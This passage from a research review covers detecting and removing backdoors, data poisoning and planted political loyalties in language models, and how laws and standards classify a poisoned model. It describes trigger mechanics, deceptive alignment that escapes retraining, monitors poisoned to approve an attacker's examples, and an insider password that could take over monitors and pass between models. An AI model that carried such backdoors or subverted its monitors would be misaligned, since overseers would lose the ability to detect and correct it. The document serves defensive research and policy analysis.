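| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned data | No such barrier, given enough labelled triggers |

### From the theorems to trained networks

None of these proofs shows that the backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. The circuits in ARC's impossibility theorem are built to look random, whereas commercial models are useful because their answers follow patterns they could learn in training. The theorem does show that no efficient method can detect backdoors in every possible network, so a developer who claims to have a reliable detector has to say what kinds of network it covers.

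The positive theorem is also hard to apply. For a model with 4 billion weights, it covers only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 4 billion, and each copy would need far more than 4 billion samples. ARC notes that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks and that learning often does much better in practice, so a less demanding version with ordinary training might still work.

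For deceptive alignment, ARC argues that $\varepsilon$, the rate at which a deceptive model and a well-behaved one disagree, should be at most about $1/d$. If it were higher, the two would disagree repeatedly during training, and training would remove the deception. The argument doesn't apply to a poisoned model, because the attacker's examples train it to give the bad answer on the trigger. An attacker still has other reasons to choose a rare trigger.

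Even so, Christiano and colleagues doubt that retraining would catch a deceptive model, because its trigger would not be random. The retrained copies would also learn in much the same way as the original, so they could become deceptive for the same reasons. ARC adds that the same problem could affect other methods that look for a more "normal" function close to the suspect one, because these methods may favour reasoning from goals as a simple and general strategy.

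They have more hope for mechanistic defences. To detect that it has left training, a model must use some internal process that is inactive on most inputs, and a defence might notice when that process becomes active. The simplest such defence, flagging any input that produces an unusual pattern inside the network, can fail. Their paper gives a backdoored logical formula in which every operation receives only patterns that are common on random inputs, although rewriting the formula in an equivalent form would reveal the trigger.

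### What a training record can add

The defender in ARC's game never learns how the attacker made the function, whereas a developer can review its own training run. ARC suggests studying a version of the game where the defender sees the attacker's computations, as a stand-in for watching the model train. Under data poisoning, the training record would also contain the attacker's examples. These are the labelled triggers that Kaneko's defender needs, but the developer would still have to find them in the data.

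A training record helps much less if the attacker kept it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their random-feature backdoor remains undetectable even when the company discloses the random numbers it used, because the tampered numbers look random too. Proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data wouldn't help either. The bank would have to supply the random numbers itself, demand proof that the company drew them fairly, or get them from several servers, at least one of them honest. These measures would protect the bank only if it had specified the training algorithm and was paying for computing power, not if it relied on the company to design the training. A developer checking its own model for deceptive alignment doesn't have this problem, because nobody had a motive to falsify the random numbers or the rest of the record.

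## How well can developers find and remove a planted behaviour in practice?

The proofs rule out a detector that works on every network, but most attackers will not hide their work with cryptography. Developers can look for an ordinary planted behaviour in the training data, the finished weights, the model's answers and its internal activity. These methods need different kinds of access, and some work only when the planted behaviour is simple.

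### Screening the training data

Developers can first try to catch poison before training, for example by having a language model flag suspicious examples in the data. Lamerton and Roger tried this on the data that gave their models a loyalty to one politician. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary user chats, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate how concerning each was as training data. They did not mention loyalty or poisoning in the prompt.

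| Share of poisoned data in the mixture | Conversations given the top rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The last column falls as the poison gets rarer, but the monitor didn't get worse. In every sample, it gave the top rating to exactly two clean conversations, and there was simply less poison to find. If the monitor flags a share $s$ of poisoned conversations and a share $f$ of clean ones, and a share $p$ of the data is poisoned, then

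$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

These small counts give rough estimates of 40% for $s$ and 2% for $f$. If 0.1% of the data were poisoned, a developer would face about fifty false alarms for each poisoned example flagged. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation, which is true if someone has time to investigate the false alarms too.

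Their poison was also blatant, since it showed an assistant encouraging political violence. They accept that subtler data could evade monitoring entirely, as the Phantom Transfer poison largely did even when the filter was set up to look for it.

### Statistics of the weights

A buyer who never saw the training data can still examine the weights. In weight analysis, the defender collects many networks, some clean and some backdoored, computes statistics on each network's weights, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The statistics shouldn't depend on the order of the neurons, because anyone can reorder the neurons in a layer without changing the network's answers. Sorting the weights before computing the statistics is one way to avoid this. Weight analysis is fast because the defender never runs the suspect network on any input.

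Reese and colleagues report that in the TrojAI programme, weight analysis worked best on small networks, when the defender had reference networks for comparison, and weakened as models grew. A simple calculation shows one likely reason. Suppose a backdoor changes $k$ of a network's $N$ weights by an amount $\delta$, and the defender looks only at the average weight. If the weights vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the ratio of the backdoor's effect to the ordinary variation is

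$$\frac{k\delta/N}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}} = \frac{k\,\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{N}}$$

If $k$ stays the same, the backdoor is ten times harder to detect in a network 100 times as large. The teams used statistics better than a simple average, but a small change is still harder to detect among more weights. Reference networks are also a problem, because nobody can afford to train hundreds of very large models for comparison.

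### Searching for the trigger

Trigger search, also called trigger inversion, works backwards from a network's answers to an input that would set off a backdoor. The early example is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which was for image classifiers. For each label $t$, the defender looks for the smallest patch that makes the network answer $t$ whatever the image shows:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(F((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

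Here $m$ marks the pixels that the patch covers, $\Delta$ gives their colours, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large patch. Without a backdoor, a patch has to be large to make a road-sign network classify every sign as a speed limit. If the network has a backdoor for that label, a small sticker is enough. The defender therefore suspects a backdoor when one label needs a much smaller patch than the others.

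Reese and colleagues call trigger search "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew. They list results for 17 rounds, summarised here by the best team's AUROC. This is the measure from the 2022 contest, and guessing scores 50% on it.

| Kind of model | Rounds | Best AUROC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 86–93% |
| Language tasks, such as judging sentiment | 5 | 92–95% |
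| Object detectors | 2 | 93–96% |
| Agents in a simulated world | 2 | 100% |
| Malware and network-traffic classifiers | 2 | 71–99% |
| Large language models | 1 | 100% |

A high AUROC is less useful to a buyer than it looks, because it measures how well a detector ranks many networks. A buyer usually has one network and wants to know how likely it is to contain a backdoor. TrojAI's other measure, cross-entropy, penalises confident wrong answers, and lower scores are better. In an image round, one team's detector had an AUROC of 71% but a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every network a 50% chance of containing a backdoor. In the language-model round, two teams ranked every model correctly, but their cross-entropies of 0.28 and 0.32 correspond to giving the right answer a probability of only about 75%.

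The perfect scores for language models also depended on which models the testers included. The backdoors had fixed triggers and fixed responses, and had to work more than 95% of the time. Four detectors had an AUROC of 100% on these models. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a very small sample, and a similar test in an earlier question-answering round lowered the typical score by less than five points. But defenders can't ignore less reliable backdoors, because an attacker may be able to try the trigger many times.

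Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do a lot of work for each new domain. Even among image classifiers, a detector that did well on the December 2020 round did poorly on those of August 2020 and February 2021. Later analysis found that many detectors coped with changes of architecture but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and the kind of trigger, none of which the defender controls in a real attack. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team.

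The search is even harder in text. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, so there are over $10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers. A defender also can't change a word slightly, the way they can change a colour.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, reduce the search by taking candidate triggers from the model's own output. Models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced their poisoned examples more accurately than their clean ones. The scanner, which Microsoft's researchers built for models whose weights are available, has four steps:

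1. It prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, using 510 different sampling settings, and collects what the model writes.
2. It finds strings that recur in this text, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It places each candidate in front of ordinary prompts, scores the model's reaction, and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

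The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. Attention from the rest of the prompt to a trigger is usually low. A trigger also makes the output less random and moves it away from the normal answer. For a candidate $x$, averaged over prompts $p$, the score is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

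where $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the randomness of the output, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is higher when the model is still likely to give its normal answer. The Greek letters are weights, and a low total is suspicious. Randomness here means entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ over the possible next tokens, which is close to zero when the model is certain to write one particular sentence.

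Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. After a trigger, most of the backdoored models repeated a fixed hateful sentence, and six wrote insecure code.

| Models | Tested | Reported as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence after the trigger | 41 | 36 |
| Insecure code after the trigger | 6 | 5 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but testing only 13 clean models can't rule out a rate as high as 20%. Even a 1% rate would produce 100 false alarms for every 10,000 clean models scanned on a public sharing site.

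The scanner did better than two rivals, BAIT and ICLScan, whose detection rates were lower than their own papers had claimed. The comparison is rough, since BAIT's reported rates don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed. The researchers say their method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but this is true only of the first three steps. The fourth measured the similarity between answers to detect the fixed sentence, and used a code-checking program to detect the insecure code. Someone who didn't think of checking code might have the right trigger among the ten candidates and not notice what it did.

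Inputs other than the exact trigger can set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could elicit harmful responses. This helps defenders, who may need to recover only part of the trigger. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

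Microsoft says that the scanner works best on fixed responses and recommends using it alongside other defences. Its dependence on leaked text is a serious limit. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, planted with Harry Potter as the subject. Only one text had anything to do with the backdoor. This wasn't a test of the whole scanner, but it suggests that a trigger made of a topic and a tone leaks much less than a fixed string. The scanner also has no string to recover when the trigger is a position, as in *MetaBackdoor*. An attacker who edits weights directly, as in Lazarus, may leave no poisoned examples in the model's memory.

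### Behavioural audits

An auditor who can't see a model's weights can only converse with it. Lamerton and Roger measured how much such an auditor finds, depending on what the auditor already knows. They used five kinds of prepared prompts, which asked the model directly about its loyalty, supplied the beginning of its answer, supplied the beginning of its private notes, treated it as a plain text predictor, or let it write both sides of a conversation. They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds its own conversations with the model and scores them.

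The table covers the three main models, which have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each figure for prepared prompts is the share of 30 answers, from one model to one kind of prompt, that revealed the loyalty. The figure at the last level instead covers all five kinds of prompt for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| What the auditor knows | Prepared prompts | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No clear difference from untrained models |
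| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No clear difference |
| 3. Also what activates the loyalty | 0% | No clear difference |
| 4. The principal, but not what activates the loyalty | 0–17% | No clear difference |
| 5. Both | 18% | Loyalty appeared in 40–50% of audits |

None of the 1,350 answers at the first three levels revealed anything. Even the success at the last level is doubtful, because the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of Petri's audits, more than its trained counterpart. The judging model was also unreliable. Inspection showed that about a third of the answers it flagged in the prepared audits were false alarms.

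Knowing the principal helped more than knowing what activated the loyalty. The loyalty needed both the right politician and the right kind of user, so an auditor who knew only about the users would rarely have met both conditions. This supports Kwon and colleagues' view that auditors should work through a list of plausible principals, but testing 200 principals under 50 possible conditions, with 20 audits of each combination, would take 200,000 conversations. The auditor would also have to compare the results with those for other principals, because the prepared prompts still appeared to reveal a loyalty 4% to 8% of the time when Lamerton and Roger substituted four other politicians at the highest level of knowledge.

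An auditor might get better results than these with a broader loyalty, because this one rarely appeared outside the kind of conversation used in training. Other audits could face the same problem, because an attacker would prefer a loyalty that rarely appears.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, March 2025) describes an auditing game in which teams with different kinds of access to a model looked for its hidden objective. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions, but tools for interpreting the model's internal activity could recover the objective. Access to the training data also helped. The two studies used different models and planted aims, so the same tools may not find a narrow political loyalty. Lamerton and Roger did not try any method that uses the weights, but they conclude that developers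 probably need both such methods and data monitoring, alongside conversation with the model.

### Reading the activations

The simplest tool for reading a network's activations is a linear probe. The defender records activations while the bad behaviour is occurring and while it isn't, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$d = \mu_{\text{bad}} - \mu_{\text{normal}}$$

For a new input with activations $h$, the defender calculates $d \cdot h$ and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold.

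Reese and colleagues describe probes built for the backdoors in 40 language models. Using the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had a mean AUROC of 93.5% and a median of 99.3%. Choosing the layer by its test score slightly inflates these results, but most probes did well from about the fourth layer onwards. The planting method mattered much more than the choice of layer. Probes averaged 99.8% when the training data put the attacker's response straight after the trigger, and 86.5% when the response could come anywhere later.

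Defenders need triggered inputs to build these probes, and they usually have none. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more promising result from deliberately backdoored models. Probes detected with an AUROC above 99% that a model was about to misbehave, even when researchers built them from generic pairs of contrasting examples that didn't contain the trigger. A monitor might therefore recognise misbehaviour as it starts, even if nobody knows the trigger. The same paper cautions that the signal may be missing in another family of models, or in a model that an attacker has trained to evade a known probe.

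A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed the switch, and turning some on could cause it without the trigger. A defender who finds features that reliably detect a trigger therefore hasn't necessarily found the part of the network to remove.

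### Comparing with a trusted original

If a developer has a trusted copy of the weights, any unexplained difference in the stored file is suspicious. Comparing the two is much less informative if a supplier has fine-tuned the model for legitimate reasons, because fine-tuning may have changed a large share of the weights.

The defender can then compare how the two models process the same text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked the 512 texts from the Harry Potter test by how differently the suspect model and a reference model processed them. The only relevant text came second, between texts of numbers and arithmetic that were essentially noise. The relevant text was an ordinary question about a book title and would not have set off the backdoor, so the comparison pointed towards the trigger without finding it.

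Some TrojAI teams had no trusted copy of the suspect network, so they trained several "student" networks to imitate it and tested whether it differed from them. This resembles the retraining defence in ARC's game, and Reese and colleagues name it among the most successful methods when little data is available. Forethought suggests using a student while the main model is in service. Developers would train a smaller model on data without the trigger, then watch for inputs on which the two models disagree more than usual. Both methods assume that the student doesn't pick up the backdoor, but experiments on subliminal learning have shown that it sometimes can. Even when developers have a trusted copy, it may contain the backdoor too if the poison entered during pre-training.

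### Removing what was found

If a developer knows the trigger, training the model to respond properly to it can weaken the backdoor a great deal. If the trigger is unknown, the developer has to change the model or its inputs without knowing exactly what to change. TrojAI scored attempts at removal with a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

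where ASR is the attack success rate. For clean models the first factor is 1, so the measure shows how much accuracy the treatment costs a model that had nothing wrong with it.

One team tried three methods on networks that classify street signs. The first, pruning, removes suspicious weights. The other two use a second network, trained on 288 example classifiers, half of them backdoored, to recognise the activations a trigger produces. One of these methods then rejects the input, and the other corrects the activations.

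| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

The programme's report gives the last figure as 0.97 in one place, but 0.94 fits the other columns. Pruning seriously damaged clean models, so a buyer who used it as a precaution could make a good model useless. Correction did much better, but the attack still worked 7% of the time.

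Selective amnesia, another TrojAI method, doesn't require example backdoors. The defender trains the network on clean inputs with random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled inputs. The paper on latent compromise reports that targeted latent adversarial training also improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Developers using this method disturb the model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well anyway, so they don't have to find an input that provokes the behaviour.

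Reese and colleagues still list complete removal as unsolved. Nobody could guarantee that a treated model was clean, and calculating fidelity requires knowing the trigger. A real buyer wouldn't know it, so they could measure how much accuracy the model lost in treatment but not how much of the backdoor remained. Forethought proposes that defenders plant ten triggers of their own, train them all away and see whether an unknown one goes with them. Defenders could at least measure their success on the ten, though the attacker's trigger might respond differently.

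### Flaws that nobody planted

Some of these findings apply only to backdoors. The Microsoft scanner relies on the model having memorised poisoned training data and having a short trigger, and a model that became deceptive over a long training run might have neither. Weight-analysis detectors are trained on networks that researchers deliberately backdoored, so a high score doesn't show that they would detect a flaw that arose naturally. Comparing a model with a trusted original doesn't help if the original developed the flaw during its own training.

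Trigger search applies a little more widely because it can find accidental weaknesses as well as planted ones. This makes it harder for a buyer to tell whether someone tampered with a model, but it helps a developer who wants to fix whatever is wrong.

The findings about audits apply to misalignment of any origin. Marks and colleagues' auditors were looking for an objective, and the tools that read it from the model's internals didn't depend on an attacker having planted it. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that conversation alone will miss any misbehaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. An accidental aim may be even harder to guess than a planted loyalty, because it might not favour any person or organisation the auditor could list. But it may appear in more situations than a loyalty that an attacker has tuned to pass audits.

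Probes built without a trigger may also apply to both problems. But their results so far come from planted backdoors, and Lamerton and Roger say it is still an open question whether the probes would work on a model that became deceptive through training in a way that resists them.

### When the monitor is poisoned

Many of these defences use a language model as the monitor. Lamerton and Roger used one to read the training data and another to judge the audits. If an attacker has poisoned the monitor, it could flag every ordinary bad example and still approve the attacker's examples.

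The attacker may not need separate access to a running monitor, because a monitor that checks training data or another model's output has to process text that may contain the trigger. Forethought points out that an insider who had planted a password to switch off safety training could also use it to take over monitors that would otherwise report him, and that one model could pass the password to the next.

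Adding monitors helps only if they don't all miss the same examples. Suppose each of two monitors catches 40% of poisoned examples. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 64%. If both learned the same backdoor from the same web pages, and the poisoned examples contain its trigger, they may catch none. Two models from the same company therefore give less protection than they appear to, since they may share much of their training data. A monitor from another developer is better, but it could still have been trained on the same public text.

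Developers can test a monitor by including known bad examples in the material it checks. This would expose a monitor that is poor at the job, but not one that fails only when the trigger is present, because the examples probably wouldn't contain the trigger, just as the road-sign customer's test images didn't contain the sticker. Checks that don't use a language model are harder to compromise in this way. Microsoft's scanner doesn't use a language model as a judge, and its test for insecure code uses a conventional program with rules that engineers can read. No such program can yet judge whether a long piece of advice secretly favours someone, so the defences against secret loyalties depend most heavily on monitors that could have secret loyalties themselves.

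## How do laws, standards and company policies classify a poisoned model?

A company that finds a planted behaviour in its model may have to report it to a regulator or its customers, in which case it has to decide how to classify it. Most of the official documents that mention poisoning classify it as a security attack. This works less well when a model has a loyalty that nobody can explain than when somebody has identified the attacker, because several of the rules apply only if an outsider caused the behaviour.

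### Two catalogues of attacks

In the taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as "adversarial attacks during the training stage". They number each type of attack and classify it by the property it damages. For models that generate text or images, they list backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy, and a corrupted model from a supplier under supply-chain attacks. The same backdoor can therefore be classified differently depending on whether it arrived in the training data or inside a downloaded model.

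The taxonomy leaves out flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use", so it doesn't cover a model that learned a hidden condition from data no one had tampered with, even if that model behaves exactly like a poisoned one.

The index lists "misaligned outputs" as a type of attack. The corresponding section covers indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. The attacker doesn't change the weights, and the bad behaviour may stop once the instructions are removed. A security analyst who calls an assistant "misaligned" could therefore mean nearly the opposite of what an alignment researcher means by the word.

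An attack in this taxonomy doesn't require a break-in. Vassilev and colleagues' first real-world example of poisoning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and users corrupted it in less than a day. Microsoft then took it down.

Security teams often describe incidents using ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Under its entry *Poison AI Model*, an adversary may edit the weights, train the model on poisoned data, fine-tune it further or interfere with training in some other way. This is broader than data poisoning, which has its own entry, *Poison Training Data*. Both entries, like all the others in the catalogue, describe actions by an adversary. *Poison AI Model* describes the resulting change as a general loss of performance or as something limited to "targeted topics,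 concepts, or facts". A bias towards one brand fits that description, but a loyalty that the model can act on in any subject, by means it chooses itself, doesn't fit it well.

MITRE ATLAS lists the use of a trigger separately, as *Insert Backdoor Trigger*. This is useful when one person plants a backdoor and another triggers it, as with the bank's backdoored loan classifier. But MITRE describes inserting a trigger as done "in conjunction with" poisoning a model, so no entry exactly covers a stranger who discovers an accidental trigger and uses it, although the damage would be the same.

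MITRE also maintains D3FEND, a catalogue of defences that reproduces these entries. The entries do not yet have any "artifacts" in D3FEND, which are the links between attacks and their countermeasures.

Neither catalogue binds anyone. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and the taxonomy includes a statement that it creates no legal requirement and no legal defence.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 15 covers their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity clause, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin in April 2024, requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must address weaknesses including data poisoning, model poisoning and "model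 flaws".

No provider has to comply with the high-risk rules yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade body.

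The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits the dishonest contractor in the road-sign example. It fits an employee of the developer less well, since employees aren't obviously third parties. It hardly fits an executive with the final say over training, or an older model that tampers with its successor. If the behaviour arose by accident, nobody attempted to cause it.

The term "model flaws" may narrow this last gap. Suppose a loan-scoring system approves every application that contains a certain odd phrase, and nobody planted the phrase. Applicants who knowingly used it would be third parties exploiting a flaw, so a provider that knew about the flaw would have good reason to fix it whatever its origin. An accidental bias that nobody could exploit would instead have to come under Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

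*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that both adversarial and non-adversarial causes can change a model's output in unintended ways, and that either can act through the training data. Machine-learning research on robustness covers both, but a lawyer applying the Act's cybersecurity clause has to separate them.

### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed

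General-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots, have their own rules in the Act. These took effect in August 2025, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. The Commission's AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones. For a model released this autumn, these rules matter more than Article 15.

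Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice written by independent experts. Those that don't sign must satisfy the Act in some other way. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and DeepSeek isn't on the list. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and their "systemic" risks, meaning risks on a very large scale.

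That chapter mentions poisoning under "model-independent information", which signatories promise to gather about each risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) suggests several ways to gather it: web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, and reviews of training data "for indications of data poisoning or tampering". This placement is unexpected because a model depends on its training data. The review is only an example, so a signatory could choose other methods.

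Another part of the chapter suits poisoned models better because it applies whatever the cause of the problem. Each signatory writes a safety framework and must reassess it if there are reasonable grounds to think it no longer works. One example the chapter gives is a model that has developed "materially changed capabilities and/or propensities". A secret loyalty is a propensity, whether it came from an intruder, an executive or an accident of training.

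The code's security duties are narrower. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises them as protecting models and physical infrastructure against unauthorised release, access or theft, with attention to insider risks. Like Google DeepMind's measures against theft, they are mostly meant to stop a model from getting out, so they do little against poisoned web pages, though the attention to insiders does help with the employee whom Article 15 might miss.

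The code leaves developers to decide whether a security team or an alignment team should deal with a poisoned model. If a model's risks are unacceptable, the company must adopt "safety and/or security" measures. Each company's framework must describe how it divides responsibility for assessing and reducing risks, and signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework.

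### Britain and the United States

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is voluntary and meant to become the basis of an international standard, lists data poisoning first among the security risks that distinguish AI from other software. The consultation that preceded it, the *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, covered security risks to AI "rather than wider issues such as safety". Under that division, security staff are responsible for a loyalty planted in a model by poisoning, but not for an identical one that arose by accident.

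American policy also assumes an attacker, but the suspect is the company that built the model, or its government, whereas Article 15 is meant to protect a system from outsiders. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to study the use of "adversaries' AI systems" in the American economy. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, quotes the plan as including "the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior".

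The plan treats domestic developers differently. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI is to work with frontier companies to evaluate national security risks, such as new kinds of cyberattack or help with weapons of mass destruction. The concern about American models is how people might use them, whereas for foreign models it is partly that the developers may have hidden something in them. Neither concern clearly covers a backdoor planted by an insider at an American company, or one that came from poisoned web pages collected by developers in both countries.

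The 2025 AI Action Plan applies mainly to the government, not to private companies, according to its entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies. CAISI tests leading American and foreign models, according to a January 2026 House Science Committee briefing, but looking for backdoors in a finished foreign model is harder than testing what it can do. Like CrowdStrike's study, an official study of DeepSeek-R1 would probably not explain the model's insecure code, so readers would still have to decide whether that code was "malicious behavior" or a side effect of censorship.

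### A hiring assistant with a favourite college

Suppose a Dutch software firm sells an assistant that ranks job applicants. The firm built it on a general-purpose model whose developer signed the EU code. An employer notices that the assistant always ranks graduates of one private college too high, and tests confirm it. Nobody had disclosed any connection with the college. The table lists four ways this could have happened and the category each would fall into.

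| How the preference got in | NIST taxonomy | Article 15's cybersecurity clause | Most relevant part of the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The college published poisoned web pages | Data poisoning | An attempt by a third party | Review of training data |
| An employee of the developer added examples | Data poisoning | Unclear | Insider risk |
| The developer's management took the college's money | Model poisoning by a supplier, as the software firm sees it | A third party to the software firm, but not to the developer | Changed propensities |
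| Accident of training | Out of scope | No attempt by anyone | Changed propensities |

Who must report the problem depends first on the harm. From December 2027 the assistant will count as high-risk because it is used for hiring, and the software firm will be its provider. The Act requires providers to report a "serious incident" to the national authority that supervises the market, and Article 73 sets the deadlines, according to the security company SOCRadar. The term covers only grave outcomes, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. A few undeserved interviews probably wouldn't qualify. If nearly all the college's students were men, the same preference could amount to unlawful discrimination, and the firm might then have to report it, whatever the college's motives.

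The developer's position is similar. Signatories of the code report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the chapter covers systemic risks, and a bias towards one college is too small to count as one. A bias towards a political party, planted with the same technique in a model that millions of people consult, could well count. So a developer might have to report the second bias in full but not the first, even if the same employee had planted both.

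None of the British or American documents described above would require anyone in this example to report. The British code and the NIST taxonomy are voluntary, and the Action Plan mainly directs government agencies. Other laws, such as those on fraud or employment discrimination, might still require a report.

The third row of the table is the most awkward for the software firm because its attacker would be its supplier, which would also hold the training records. SOCRadar points out that most organisations use AI through models and products they don't control, so the law can demand more than they can enforce. An engineer at the developer who knew about the payment could report it, and Samwald and colleagues state that the code doesn't reduce the protection EU law gives whistleblowers.

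### Filing a report before anyone knows the cause

When the employer complains, nobody knows which row applies, and examining the model may not reveal it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that backdoors can't be distinguished from naturally occurring features in the data without assumptions about the attack. Investigators who assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data can find the examples responsible. But they can't assume an attack when they are still trying to determine whether one occurred.

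The taxonomy also describes poison forensics, a technique for tracing misbehaviour in a deployed model back to the training examples that caused it. The developer could try this, but the software firm couldn't, because it doesn't have the training data. Even a successful trace wouldn't show whether somebody wrote those examples in order to change the model.

Investigators can therefore classify the case by its cause only late, if at all, but duties that depend on harm, or on a change in what the model tends to do, can apply from the start. The firm also has an interest in which cause is found. If an outsider poisoned the model, the firm is a victim, though it must show that its defences were adequate. If the model's preference arose by accident, the firm sold a faulty product. While the evidence is thin, the firm can choose whichever account suits it better.

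Two provisions of the code reduce this problem. Signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a developer can report one without first deciding whom to blame. They also recognise that they must keep records beforehand, because the relevant information is often scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company learns of an incident. Regulators could go further and ask in the first report only what the model did and whom it affected. The company could then report the cause once it had evidence, instead of having to pick a row of the table on the first day.
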